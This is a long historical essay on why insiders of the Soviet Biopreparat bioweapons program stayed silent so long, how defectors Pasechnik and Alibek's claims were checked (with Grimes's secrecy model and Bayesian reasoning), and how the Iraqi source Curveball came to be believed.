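The first row starts with the secret decree that launched the modern biological program. The Red Army had begun an earlier program in 1928 and hid it less carefully. In 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov said in a speech that his forces were "fully prepared" to use bacteriological weapons if an enemy used them first. According to Zilinskas, the civilian leaders considered this a gross indiscretion.

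Some of the delay came after insiders had spoken. The British and American governments kept Pasechnik's account quiet for more than three years, and the West ignored Mirzayanov's first article. But this doesn't explain the 18 years in which, as far as outsiders know, nobody from the modern biological program described it to a foreign government.

### Most of the staff knew too little

Biopreparat's managers divided up knowledge so that few employees could have described the program. Smithson lists four levels of access. Most recruits accepted what looked like ordinary research jobs, such as studying how a virus causes disease. At the second level, officials told them that their work would defend the country against American biological weapons. Scientists learned that the program was offensive only at the third level, and about specific weapons only at the fourth. They signed secrecy pledges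 at every stage. At the virus institute in Koltsovo, 30 of the 4,200 employees had clearance to know that the work was offensive.

Many of the others guessed. Newcomers noticed the heavy security at nearby buildings and thought it odd that they could not discuss their research with the laboratory next door. But their suspicions would have been of little use to a foreign government. A junior scientist who managed to reach an embassy could have described only guards and strange rules, which also fit defensive research.

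Even scientists who knew the purpose of their work may not have known that it was illegal. *Pravda* reported that the Biological Weapons Convention had entered into force but did not print the articles that ban the weapons and require states to destroy them. Scientists at the army's institutes did hear about the treaty, along with the claim that the Americans were breaking it. KGB officers told Biopreparat's staff that America had a program but never offered evidence. The claim gave people who disliked the work a reason to continue. Even Alibek, who had access to far more information than most, believed it until he visited America.

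### Watched at work

Biopreparat's secrecy was an extreme version of a system that covered much of the Soviet economy. *Soviet state security and the regime of secrecy* (Lezina, 2020) describes this system using KGB and government documents. Institutes, ministries and even bakeries had a First Department, which controlled all secret papers. Employees could get these papers only from its staff.

A First Department formally belonged to the workplace rather than the KGB, but in defense plants and institutes it answered to a deputy director for security. This deputy was usually a KGB officer working under cover and could recruit his own informers. In 1962 the KGB's chairman ordered the officers who ran informers in a workplace to take charge of clearances there. An employee's career could therefore depend on the officer who was collecting reports about him.

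Soviet rules left insiders few innocent explanations for disclosing a secret or contacting a foreigner. A 1947 decree imposed severe penalties for disclosing secrets even by accident. From 1948, people with access to secrets could have no contact with foreigners outside their official duties. In 1969 the KGB ordered its officers to open all the foreign mail of people who worked at or lived near the most important military and nuclear sites. The government's list of what counted as a state secret grew from 12 sections in 1926 to 146 in 1980, and from 1959 the list itself was secret, so a cautious employee would have assumed that almost everything was on it.

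Distance also helped keep insiders silent. Smithson writes that many bioweapons scientists lived in remote closed cities that did not appear on maps, and that only a few of the most trusted could travel abroad. Pasechnik, Alibek and Mirzayanov all worked in Leningrad or Moscow, where foreigners were much easier to find, and this probably helped them speak out.

The scientists also had a lot to lose, including good salaries, access to special stores and holidays in places closed to most citizens. Pasechnik told Urban that many of his colleagues were cynical and saw no reason to give up a "high-paid job". He had a motive to contrast himself with those who stayed, and Smithson's interviews suggest that fear mattered at least as much. Many scientists objected to the work but thought they could not safely quit.

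Those who objected had nowhere to complain. Censors checked newspapers and broadcasts before publication, and the legislature approved whatever the Communist Party proposed. The biological program had its own judges and lawyers in the Ministry of Justice. According to Waller, the chemists who eventually went public had first tried to work quietly through the system, without success.

### What changed between 1986 and 1992

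The Soviet government itself began to bring insiders into contact with foreigners. Alibek told PBS Frontline that around 1986 or 1987 the government asked Biopreparat whether it could open some sites to visitors without revealing what they were for. In 1989, according to The New York Times, Pasechnik's superiors let him go to France for a laboratory equipment deal, partly to reward his past work.

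Pasechnik's defection helped make Alibek's possible, because it led to the exchange of visits during which Alibek met the Pentagon official he later asked for help.

The press also became freer, though less so on military subjects. Tsypkin (1990), in *Glasnost and Secrecy in the Soviet Military*, a study for the US Defense Department, notes that a new press law had abolished censorship before publication. But the General Staff kept its own censors, who could punish a newspaper for printing "military secrets", which no law defined. The legislature had a new committee on defense and state security, but arms industry executives, senior officers and party officials dominated it. Tsypkin adds that the admissions about Krasnoyarsk and Soviet nuclear doctrine came from civilians, without support from the military command. By the end of 1990, a chemist with a complaint might find a newspaper to print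 it but could not count on anyone to protect him afterward.

Meanwhile the KGB was losing control. In *The Problems of Perestroika*, Miles (2021) studied the agency's top-secret internal journal, where officers wrote frankly about their difficulties from 1987. They did not know how to respond to strikes or ethnic violence, and some had no working vehicles to chase smugglers in. In August 1991 the KGB's chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov, took part in the failed coup against Gorbachev.

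Insiders still had reason to be afraid, so an end to fear does not explain why they spoke. The officers in Miles's study mostly described disorder in the streets, factories and border regions, and secret institutes were easier to control. The KGB was still watching Alibek after he resigned in 1992, as he told The Independent, and the security police jailed Mirzayanov that October. In December, eight months after Yeltsin's decree, Urban visited Pasechnik's old institute. The new director told him that it had never had any direct contact with making biological weapons, although officials in Moscow had already confirmed that it had worked on them. One of the scientists whispered to Urban not to believe the director.

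Money explains the insiders' silence less well than it seems to. The economic collapse of 1991 cut the program's funding so deeply that work nearly stopped, which removed much of the financial reason to stay silent. Alibek later said that thousands of weapons scientists had lost their jobs or did not have enough work. Very few of them spoke publicly. Mirzayanov lost his job only after he had published his first article.

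### Did insiders need glasnost and the collapse?

Pasechnik needed a trip abroad to tell what he knew, not the collapse of the Soviet Union or a free press. He left more than two years before the collapse and took his information to the British government. Gorbachev's reforms may have made his superiors more willing to approve the trip, but they also had a practical reason to send him, since Biopreparat wanted the French equipment.

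Other Soviet insiders had passed important secrets to the West long before Gorbachev. Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in military intelligence, gave Britain and the United States documents on Soviet missiles in 1961 and 1962. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat in a senior post at the United Nations, spied for the CIA before he defected in New York in 1978. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Moscow radar design bureau, photographed secret papers for the CIA from 1979 until his arrest in 1985, many of them borrowed from his bureau's First Department. *Affaire Farewell, l'espion de la DST au coeur de la guerre froide*, an account from the French intelligence veterans' association AASSDN, describes how Vladimir Vetrov spied for France after serving in Paris. The Soviet authorities executed Penkovsky, Tolkachev and Vetrov.

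These cases show that strict secrecy and the threat of death did not stop every insider. Penkovsky, Shevchenko and Vetrov had all worked or traveled abroad. Tolkachev had not, but he lived in Moscow and could keep approaching American diplomats until the CIA responded. A virologist in Siberia had neither opportunity, which may explain why the biological program kept its secrets longer.

Shevchenko had worked on disarmament at the Foreign Ministry. In his 1985 memoir, published four years before Pasechnik's testimony, he described Soviet support for the Biological Weapons Convention as a cynical deception, because the military had no intention of giving up the weapons. But he was reporting the attitudes of officials in Moscow, and he could not describe the work inside Biopreparat's laboratories as Pasechnik could.

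Insiders had described the older biological program under even less liberal conditions. Zilinskas writes that German intelligence officers were able to name suspected biological weapons institutes around Moscow and Leningrad by questioning Soviet prisoners of war who had worked at military facilities. Some of what the prisoners said was wrong, but much of it was useful. They could talk because the German army had taken them out of the Soviet state's reach.

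Insiders who told a foreign government needed contact with foreigners more than political freedom. Glasnost mattered much more to Mirzayanov, because no Soviet newspaper could have printed his article in 1980. It also mattered to Shevardnadze, who needed a legislature that would hear his speech and a leadership that would let him give it. The Soviet collapse probably mattered most to Alibek, who lost his country and his career within a few months.

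Even together, these changes did not make everyone talk. The Defense Ministry's biologists lived through the same glasnost, coup and collapse as Biopreparat's, but none is known to have defected.

### How rare was a disclosure?

Smithson estimates that about 30,000 of Biopreparat's staff worked on weapons. There was one major disclosure in the 16 years between Biopreparat's creation in 1973 and Pasechnik's defection. The chance that any one of these employees would make such a disclosure in a given year was therefore roughly 1 in 480,000 (30,000 employees times 16 years).

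This rate includes thousands of people who had nothing to disclose. At Koltsovo, about 0.7 percent of staff were fully informed. If the proportion was the same across Biopreparat, some 214 people were fully informed, and the rate among them would have been one disclosure per 3,400 person-years or so.

Both rates depend on a single event, which could easily have happened much earlier or not at all. If disclosures occur at random, there is a 2.5 percent chance of seeing one or none in 16 years when the true average for that period is 5.6, and the same chance of seeing at least one when the true average is 0.025. These limits give a 95 percent range for fully informed staff of roughly one disclosure per 600 person-years to one per 135,000. With 214 such people, the average wait for a first disclosure could be anything from three years to more than 600.

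That range accounts only for chance, and the inputs are also doubtful. Biopreparat did not have 30,000 weapons staff in 1973. If it grew steadily from nothing, the number of person-years halves and the rate becomes one disclosure per 1,700 person-years. Koltsovo's 0.7 percent may not apply elsewhere. Other insiders may have spoken to Western intelligence services that never disclosed the contact. If the count runs to 1992 and includes Alibek and the unnamed defector from Pasechnik's institute, there are three disclosures in 19 years, or about one per 1,400 person-years.

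### Grimes's model of how long secrets last

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a general formula for the chance that a secret has come out after a given time. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing, for example, would have needed too many people to stay hidden. For a group of constant size, the formula is:

L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

N is the number of people who know the secret, p is each person's chance of leaking it in a year, and t is the number of years. The chance that nobody leaks in a given year is (1 − p)^N, and L is the chance that the secret has come out by year t. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula for groups that grow or shrink but left the results for groups of constant size unchanged.

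Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets: the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance, the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. His estimates run from about 4 in a million per person per year, or one leak per 244,000 person-years, to 2.45 in 10,000, or one leak per 4,100 person-years. The two estimates for Biopreparat are fairly close to the two ends of this range.

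The model's estimate for Biopreparat depends heavily on how many people are counted as knowing the secret. If 30,000 people knew, Grimes's lowest leak rate gives an even chance of exposure within six years and an 84 percent chance within 16, so the program's long secrecy looks somewhat lucky. If 214 people knew, the same leak rate gives a 1.4 percent chance of exposure within 16 years. His highest rate raises that to 56 percent, which makes Pasechnik's timing look quite ordinary.

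The 1.4 percent figure is misleading because it combines two ways of counting. To give conspirators the benefit of the doubt, Grimes calculated his lowest leak rate by dividing one leak among all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency, most of whom probably knew nothing about the surveillance. But he writes that only people with adequate knowledge of a deception should count toward N, and a rate calculated from a whole workforce should not be applied only to the people who knew.

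*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen 2022) criticizes these headcounts, but its more basic objection is that Grimes studied only secrets that had come out. His leak rates may therefore be too high for secrets in general, and nobody can correct for this because nobody knows how many secrets are still hidden. Biopreparat was selected in the same way, since we can use it as an example only because Pasechnik defected.

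Hagen also disputes Grimes's assumption that one leak is enough to expose a secret. Other insiders had revealed parts of the National Security Agency's surveillance years before Edward Snowden, but Snowden brought documents. The Soviet cases support Hagen. Shevchenko's remarks about the convention did not expose Biopreparat, and Mirzayanov had to publish twice before the West paid attention.

The Soviet record fits another of the model's assumptions even worse. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper by Grimes, describes the process as "memoryless", meaning that a leak is no more likely in one year than in another unless the number of people changes. But all three known defectors from Biopreparat in this period left between October 1989 and the end of 1992. If each had been equally likely to leave at any time since 1973, the chance of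 all three leaving so late would be less than 1 in 200. Their departures were not entirely independent, since Pasechnik's defection led to the visits that helped Alibek get out, but this too means that the risk of a leak changed over time.

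## How were the defectors' claims checked, and which failed?

How far a witness should change anyone's mind depends on how likely his claim was before he spoke, and on how much more probable his report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Statisticians call the second quantity the likelihood ratio. The arithmetic is simplest with odds:

odds after the report = odds before it × (probability of the report if the claim is true ÷ probability of the report if it is false)

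To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in October 1989 an analyst saw one chance in four, or odds of 1 to 3, that a large weapons program was hidden behind civilian Soviet institutes. A defecting institute director would describe such a program 60 percent of the time if it existed and 6 percent of the time if it did not. His description is therefore ten times as likely if the program exists, so it raises the odds to 10 to 3, or a probability of 77 percent.

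A second defector with the same ratio would raise the odds to 100 to 3, or 97 percent, but only if the two reports are independent, meaning that the two men are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. If the second man heard the story from the first, he would repeat it whether or not it was true, so his likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 77 percent. Colleagues who saw different things but shared some gossip fall in between. If the second man's report, given what the first has already said, is twice as probable when the claim is true as when it is false, the probability rises to 87 percent.

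A witness with a motive to tell a story is more likely to make a false report. If the director would describe a nonexistent program 30 percent of the time because he wanted asylum, the ratio drops from 10 to 2, and the analyst's estimate that the program exists rises to only 40 percent. Surprising claims also need better evidence. With a ratio of 10, a claim that initially had a one in 20 chance of being true still has only a 34 percent chance, so an analyst can reasonably believe a witness about one thing and doubt him about another.

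### Biopreparat's existence and size

Alibek's account and the January 1991 visits both supported Pasechnik's central claim that Biopreparat was a front for a very large offensive program. Neither was fully independent of him, since Alibek had worked in the same organization and the visitors knew from Pasechnik what to look for.

The Soviet documents that Hoffman published are better corroboration. Pasechnik's information prompted the protest that led Lev Zaikov to write his letter to Gorbachev, but Zaikov knew about the program independently of Pasechnik. The Russian government also had its own files when it admitted the program in 1992. The documents and the admission show that the program existed without relying on either defector's word.

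The size of the program is less certain. Pasechnik put Biopreparat at 25,000 employees and Alibek at 32,000, a fairly small gap given how many of them did civilian work. Smithson gives about 65,000 people for the whole program, but she relies heavily on Alibek's memoir for such figures, so her agreement with him is little extra evidence. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production. According to CISSM, the history he wrote with Zilinskas draws on Central Committee papers as well as interviews, so it has a much broader base of evidence than one person's memory.

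Alibek's figure for the pace of the work looks too high. In *Biohazard*, he and Handelman write that in 1988 Biopreparat was developing a new biological weapon every year. Zaikov's letter credited the military with 12 preparations by 1985, and Leitenberg counts 13 agents that the Soviet Union had tested and could deliver by 1990. The difference between those totals suggests about one new weapon in five years. However, Zaikov was a selective witness, and Alibek may have been counting projects that never reached the army.

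Fewer of Pasechnik's claims have failed, partly because he made fewer in public. He gave Urban an interview and wrote no memoir. His report that officials had discussed giving germs to special forces or terrorists remains unconfirmed. Smithson mentions a later Russian intelligence report, but it described a different kind of attack, carried out secretly on an enemy's crops and livestock.

### What Stepnogorsk could make, and what the Soviet Union did make

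Alibek had run the Stepnogorsk plant, so inspecting it was a good test of what he knew firsthand. In 1995 Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, let in an American team led by Andy Weber of the Defense Department, according to the encyclopedia article *Stepnogorsk Scientific and Technical Institute for Microbiology*. One building held ten four-story fermenters. Smithson writes that it could have made 300 metric tons of anthrax in ten months.

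The CIA and the Defense Department had concluded that Alibek exaggerated how much the Soviet Union could make or did make in a year. Smithson answers that visitors found astonishing production capacity. This is a good answer about what the country could make, and Leitenberg goes further, estimating that the standby plants together could have started producing thousands of tons within a year of an order. But capacity doesn't establish how much the country did make, and Stepnogorsk never ran at full capacity.

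Alibek knew less about actual output, which the army controlled. He told PBS Frontline that the army had stored 20 tons of smallpox, his best-known figure, but other accounts describe the figure differently. In *The Bioweaponeers*, a magazine profile of Alibek, Preston (1998) wrote that the stockpile was never below 20 tons and consisted of dry powder. Smithson gives 20 tons of liquid as the amount made each year. Someone has evidently confused a stockpile with a year's production. Experts consulted for a review of *Biohazard* in The New York Review of Books thought Alibek's smallpox figure improbably high.

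His claim that the Soviet Union had produced hundreds of tons of anthrax is better supported. The historian Alex Wellerstein heard Leitenberg speak in Washington in July 2012. In his published notes, *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Wellerstein reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas also concluded that the Soviets had made some agents by the hundreds of tons. The smallpox figure remains unverified because no outsider has inspected the stores or production records at the Defense Ministry's center in Zagorsk, where the defector said the smallpox was kept.

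### Germ warheads on the SS-18

The most prominent claim to fail is that the Soviet Union put biological warheads on the SS-18, a missile that could carry ten nuclear warheads to the United States. *Biohazard* opens with this claim. Late in the winter of 1988, General Vladimir Lebedinsky, who commanded the army's biological directorate, called Alibek to a meeting with three colonels from the General Staff. Lebedinsky told them that top leaders had decided to arm SS-18s with disease agents, and asked how long it would take to get the missiles ready. Alibek calculated that it would take ten to fourteen days.

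Leitenberg told Congress that he and Zilinskas had found no evidence of a biological warhead for any intercontinental missile. The Soviet military had spray tanks for medium bombers and small air-dropped bombs, he said, and neither could reach the continental United States. He thinks the weapons were therefore for use in Europe or against China. At the 2012 talk, he said the Soviets had worked on a biological warhead for the SS-18 but eventually scrapped the project. He dates the project's start to the 1970s, whereas *Biohazard* says nobody had considered using the missile this way before 1988.

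Leitenberg and Zilinskas also say that Alibek did not mention the SS-18 in his debriefings, which is evidence against his story about the meeting. Suppose there was an 80 percent chance that he would have told his debriefers about the meeting if it had happened. Then there was a 20 percent chance of his silence if the story is true, but he would almost certainly have been silent if he made it up later. His silence should therefore cut the odds in favor of the story to about a fifth of what they were.

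Alibek's memoir suggests why he might not have mentioned the meeting: his debriefers had told him to stick to what he knew. If he had only an even chance of mentioning a real meeting, his silence would only halve the odds that it took place. But he knew about the meeting firsthand, so it was not a strategic opinion, and it is hard to believe that American defense analysts would have ignored news of germ warheads aimed at their own cities. The debriefing records are secret, so outsiders cannot check whether he left it out.

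The story also seems to have become more definite over time. When PBS Frontline asked Alibek which American cities had been targets, he said that "we can assume New York, Los Angeles, and Chicago". In *Biohazard*, he recalled that those three and Seattle had come up at later meetings. The apparent change from assumption to memory may only reflect loose wording in the interview, where he was speaking a foreign language.

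Many later writers have repeated the claim. Preston's article describes the warheads in detail, mostly from conversations with Alibek. Smithson's 2025 study states as fact that a decision in 1988 assigned smallpox and plague to the SS-18. She cites four works for that part of her account, including *Biohazard*, Preston's article, and the history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who reject the claim. Preston also wrote a book on smallpox, and The Independent's *The Demon in the Freezer by Richard Preston* names Alibek and Pasechnik as his main sources for the 20 tons and the missiles, but does not separate what each man told him. The SS-18 story appears in several places but may rest on little more than Alibek's word.

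None of this proves that the weapon never existed, because the army controlled the missiles and its biological records remain closed. Wellerstein says Leitenberg and Zilinskas may be wrong, since it would be strange to build such an enormous program with no way of using it against the main enemy. He also considers that officials may have meant to solve the delivery problem later, and that the program may have been a bureaucracy out of control. The missile project Leitenberg describes would explain why someone might have asked Alibek about warheads in 1988. If that is what happened, Alibek mistook a plan for an existing weapon.

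### Engineered germs

Sergei Popov and Igor Domaradsky, who had both worked on Soviet genetic engineering, independently described the research that Alibek reported. Leitenberg agrees that the program's purpose after 1972 was to use molecular genetics to make germs harder to treat and detect. Some people wrongly dismissed Alibek's account when his book appeared because Stalin's favorite agronomist, Trofim Lysenko, had suppressed genetics for decades.

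It is less clear how many of the new agents became weapons. Smithson writes that the Soviets made about two tons of antibiotic-resistant plague a year. Leitenberg says that the stockpiles still contained no genetically modified strains in 1990. His account deserves more weight on this point because his sources are broader.

The most disputed claims concern hybrids of smallpox with other viruses. Alibek knew firsthand of one such project, at the Koltsovo institute, because he approved money for it in 1989. In the spring of 1990 the scientists reported success with a harmless relative of smallpox and began similar work on smallpox itself. Alibek was not confident that they would succeed, and he lost track of the project while preparing for foreign inspectors. In America he concluded from papers the team had published between 1993 and 1997 that it was following the original weapons plan.

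That last step was an inference. The scientists said they were studying the harmless virus and working toward vaccines, and their papers fit that explanation too. Alibek's debriefers told him he could not deduce intentions from the nature of research. His argument was better than they allowed, because he had funded the project and knew its purpose at the time, but he did not know what had happened to it since.

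Alibek also worried about a combination of smallpox and Ebola, which Peter Jahrling, an American army virologist who attended some of the debriefings, called "sheer fantasy". Alibek replied that weapons designers, from the machine gun to the hydrogen bomb, have never stopped when they had something deadly enough. Alibek's reply is a good reason to think that someone might want such a weapon, but it isn't evidence that anyone made one. He admitted in *Biohazard* that he had no way of knowing whether the combination existed.

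Smithson is less careful, writing that Soviet scientists did create a different smallpox hybrid and tested it on monkeys, and that they may also have made the Ebola one. The head of the Koltsovo institute, Lev Sandakhchiev, acknowledged only experiments with the harmless relative. He had an obvious reason to admit no more, since his institute was not supposed to have made weapons.

### Who paid Alibek

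Alibek needed American protection when he arrived in 1992, and the government paid him consulting fees while he briefed its officials. By March 1998 those payments had ended. Preston found him working for a private consulting firm, recently separated from his wife and worried about supporting his family. That winter he spoke publicly for the first time, on television and in Preston's article.

Alibek was a program manager at Battelle, a research organization that did government work, when he gave the May 1998 testimony published in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* (Alibek, 1998). His book *Biohazard* appeared the following year. It was marketed on its cover as the story "from the inside by the man who ran it", although Yuri Kalinin had run the program.

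Alibek later led a biodefense company and taught at George Mason University in Virginia. In 2007 David Willman reported in the Los Angeles Times that Alibek and the organizations that hired him had won about $28 million in federal grants and contracts. By then, Alibek's income had depended for years on how seriously Americans took the threat of germ weapons. He had also lent his name to pills that were supposed to strengthen the immune system. He eventually moved back to Kazakhstan to work at a university.

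Alibek's most reliable claims came first. In 1992 and 1993 he described Biopreparat in secret to officials who could compare his answers with Pasechnik's and with their own files. If he had invented an institute, they might have caught him. The readers and television viewers he addressed from 1998 could check almost nothing, and some of his most alarming stories date from then. This timing is consistent with exaggeration for money or attention but doesn't prove it, because the public had heard nothing from him before 1998 and even his old claims would have seemed new. The only good evidence that he added a claim later is that he reportedly didn't mention the SS-18 in his debriefings.

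Alibek also said things that made Russia sound less dangerous. He told PBS Frontline that its stockpiles had been destroyed in the late 1980s, and that he doubted its government would sell strains or technology abroad. By his own account, he turned down lucrative work for a man who said he represented South Korea, and put off inquiries from France and from a contact with ties to Israel. Someone who only wanted to frighten people or make money would probably have acted differently.

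Alibek's best-known defender was William Patrick, a veteran of the old American program. Patrick joined the debriefings two months after they began, and he buried his head in his hands when Alibek explained how the Soviet weapons worked. He could judge the science much better than the younger officials could, so his belief that Alibek knew the subject deserves respect. But he had no independent knowledge of what the Soviet army had built. He was also a close friend who had Alibek over for Christmas, and he made his living advising the government on the same threat.

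Smithson took a middle position in Columbia University's *The demon in the freezer?*, accepting many of Alibek's conclusions but pointing out that news organizations and people seeking funds also stood to gain from the threat. Leitenberg told an audience in 2012 that "some of Alibek is right, some is not", and warned against press stories and books based on his account. He recommended judging each claim separately.

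### What he saw, what he heard and what he inferred

Asking how Alibek knew each thing makes it easier to sort his reliable claims from the rest. His accounts of the places he ran and the papers he handled have held up well, apart from some dates and perhaps some numbers. Most of the claims that failed or remain doubtful came from what other people told him or from conclusions he drew.

A senior officer told Alibek in passing that Soviet aircraft had attacked Afghan guerrillas with glanders, mainly a disease of horses, at least once between 1982 and 1984. Alibek repeated this to his debriefers, and a startled American official told him about unexplained outbreaks among the guerrillas. Those outbreaks are weak support for the claim, because outbreaks are common among fighters living in poor conditions.

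In 1998 a Russian magazine reported that the army's Sverdlovsk facility had made microbes for damaging machinery in Afghanistan. Alibek knew of no such project, so he guessed that the magazine had confused it with glanders. He already believed the officer's story, and he took the report as corroboration even though it described something else.

Alibek made a similar mistake about the Second World War. As a medical student, he concluded from records of an outbreak of tularemia, a disease carried by rodents, that the Red Army had used it against German troops near Stalingrad in 1942. The records were real, but a natural epidemic explains them better. According to the encyclopedia article *Soviet biological weapons program*, the disease was common in the region, had broken out there the previous winter, and was already present among civilians when the Germans arrived. The war had left grain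 unharvested, so there were rodents everywhere. The historian Erhard Geissler adds that neither side's armies or intelligence services recorded such an attack at the time.

Alibek also wrote that he had heard of several Soviet weapons scientists going to Iraq and North Korea, and that a former colleague had told him of five in Iran. Leitenberg concluded that virtually no knowledge or material had spread from the program. Some scientists went to Iran, so the colleague may have been right about the number, but their presence alone would not show that they were making weapons.

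Alibek was sometimes too confident about present-day Russia as well. When PBS Frontline asked him why Moscow kept its military laboratories closed, he answered, "Because they conduct work in this area." He then said that nobody could tell what the laboratories were capable of without seeing inside them. He had never run those laboratories, so he could support only the second answer.

The SS-18 story only partly fits this pattern, because Alibek says he attended the meeting himself. If the meeting never took place, his firsthand testimony was false. If it did, he knew firsthand only that some colonels had asked him a question. He relied on Lebedinsky's word for the decision behind the question, and he inferred that the army could carry it out.

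In *Biohazard*, Alibek usually says when he is repeating what someone else told him. He attributes the glanders story to an officer whose account he could not check, and he says he lost track of the smallpox project. A careful reader can therefore separate most of the hearsay from what Alibek saw himself, but writers who repeat his claims as established facts often leave out those distinctions.

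## Why was the Iraqi source Curveball believed?

Alibek was sometimes wrong, but he had helped to run the program he described. From 2000, Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer whom American officers code-named Curveball, told German intelligence about a program that did not exist, claiming that Iraq had built truck-mounted plants for making biological weapons. The US government used his story to argue for the March 2003 invasion of Iraq. President Bush later appointed the WMD Commission, often called Robb-Silberman after its chairmen, to find out what had gone wrong. It reported in 2005 that postwar investigators had found no evidence of mobile plants or of stocks of biological agents.

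American agencies believed Curveball mainly because he confirmed what they already suspected. The offices that handled his reports also tended to assume someone else had vetted him.

### An engineer seeking asylum

Curveball flew to Munich in November 1999 and applied for asylum. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*, he first told immigration officials that he had embezzled government money and faced prison at home. After they sent him to a refugee center, he said instead that he had led a team equipping trucks to grow germs.

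Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, questioned Curveball from January 2000 to September 2001 with the help of chemists and biologists. He said he had worked at an engineering design center in Baghdad and had helped assemble a plant in 1997 at Djerf al Nadaf, a cluster of warehouses southeast of the city. He sketched the equipment, named more than a dozen co-workers and helped the Germans build a scale model of the site.

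The BND would not let American officers question him, saying that he hated Americans and spoke no English. It gave summaries to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent almost 100 reports to other American agencies. The Germans had questioned him in a mixture of languages and written their summaries in German, which the Americans translated into English and summarized again.

Some of the errors may have entered Curveball's account as intelligence agencies passed it on. German officials told the Los Angeles Times that he never claimed to have made germ weapons or to have seen anyone else make them. They said he had visited only one of the sites he named and had heard third-hand about a 1998 accident that killed 12 technicians. In the American version, he had witnessed the accident. The Germans had a reason to blame Washington, and the head of a British inquiry blamed the BND for leaving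 important details out of its reports to London. Nearly all the original records were still secret in 2007, so outsiders could not tell who had changed the third-hand story into an eyewitness account.

### How one man's story became "high confidence"

In 1999, before Curveball arrived, American agencies judged that Iraq was probably continuing work on biological weapons. A December 2000 report based on his account said that a single source suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but that analysts could not confirm this. By October 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, CIA analysts were saying that Iraq continued to make at least three agents. In October 2002 the agencies' joint National Intelligence Estimate said with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons.

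Curveball had supplied nothing new in the last year of this period. The Los Angeles Times reports that analysts had instead calculated how much seven mobile plants could make if they ran nonstop for six months.

The estimate attributed the mobile plants to multiple sources, but the three besides Curveball had provided only one report each. One of them had ties to an Iraqi exile group. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared him a fabricator in May 2002 but had not recalled his report, so analysts used it again. Another took back his story in October 2003, after the invasion.

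Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile plants to the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003, citing an eyewitness. Curveball's story also strengthened judgments on subjects he claimed to know nothing about, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. One CIA analyst told the commission that much of the agencies' confidence about chemical weapons came from their confidence about biological ones.

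### The warnings

The commission's report, the press investigation and *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, describe at least eight warnings before the invasion.

| Date | Warning | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | A doctor working with the CIA met Curveball, who was hung over and spoke excellent English | The doctor told colleagues informally and put his concern in writing only in February 2003 |
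| Early 2001 | The Germans called Curveball "out of control" and could not find him | Analysts saw a difficult man, not necessarily a dishonest one |
| 2001 | Satellite photographs showed a wall across the trucks' supposed route at Djerf al Nadaf | Analysts set the photographs aside and guessed that the wall was a temporary deception |
| April 2002 | British intelligence said some of his behavior was typical of fabricators | The same message said much of his reporting was probably true, and Britain kept supporting it |
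| Autumn 2002 | A German officer told Tyler Drumheller, the CIA's head of operations in Europe, that Curveball was probably a fabricator, by Drumheller's account | Drumheller says he passed this on; his superiors deny hearing it then |
| December 2002 | Drumheller's aide Margaret Henoch argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball | The CIA's specialist on Iraqi biological weapons won the argument, and a summary played down the doubts |
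| January 27, 2003 | The CIA's Berlin station wrote that nobody had been able to verify his information | Powell used it nine days later |
| February 8, 2003 | UN inspectors found that trucks could not have used the building as Curveball described | American officials ignored the finding |

At the December meeting, the specialist argued that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. Henoch replied that the supporting evidence showed only that Curveball had been to the places he described. According to the Los Angeles Times, when the specialist said she had confirmed many of Curveball's details on the internet, an operations officer answered that Curveball had got them from the internet too.

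The analysts asked whether such a plant could work, and American contractors confirmed that it could, but a workable design doesn't show that anyone built the plant. Henoch asked instead whether Curveball had held the job he claimed, which no American office had established.

The Defense Intelligence Agency saw itself as a "conduit" and left analysts to decide whether Curveball was credible. James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's clandestine service, also thought the analysts should decide. Drumheller did not at first realize how much depended on Curveball, because he assumed the analysts had other evidence. The Germans made a similar assumption, because American officials kept telling them three or four other sources supported the story.

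It is still unclear how far up the warnings went. Drumheller says he warned John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, before Powell's speech, and warned George Tenet, the director, by telephone the night before it. Both men deny this. According to Prados, Tenet also wrote that the German officer later denied calling Curveball a fabricator and said he had warned only that Curveball was a single source nobody could verify. Even that milder warning was a good reason not to present the story to the United Nations as fact.

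Some officials may have thought it no longer mattered whether the story was true. When the doctor put his doubts in writing just before the speech, his supervisor replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said. The supervisor later told Senate investigators he had only meant that war seemed inevitable.

### How the story collapsed

After the invasion, American investigators found Curveball's personnel file in a government storeroom in Baghdad. He had graduated last in his engineering class and worked as a trainee, though he had claimed to have graduated first and led a project. The design center had fired him in 1995, the year he said he began working on the trucks. The people he had named as colleagues on the project knew nothing about it, and travel records showed he was out of Iraq at the time of the supposed accident.

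Curveball was also willing to support new mistakes. In 2003, American forces found two trailers carrying unfamiliar equipment. When the Germans showed him photographs, he said that some components looked like ones he had installed. The CIA declared the trailers part of a weapons program, but investigators later concluded that they were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

A CIA officer finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, using satellite photographs to test his account. According to Drumheller, the officer decided within about a week that Curveball was lying. The CIA withdrew his reports that May.

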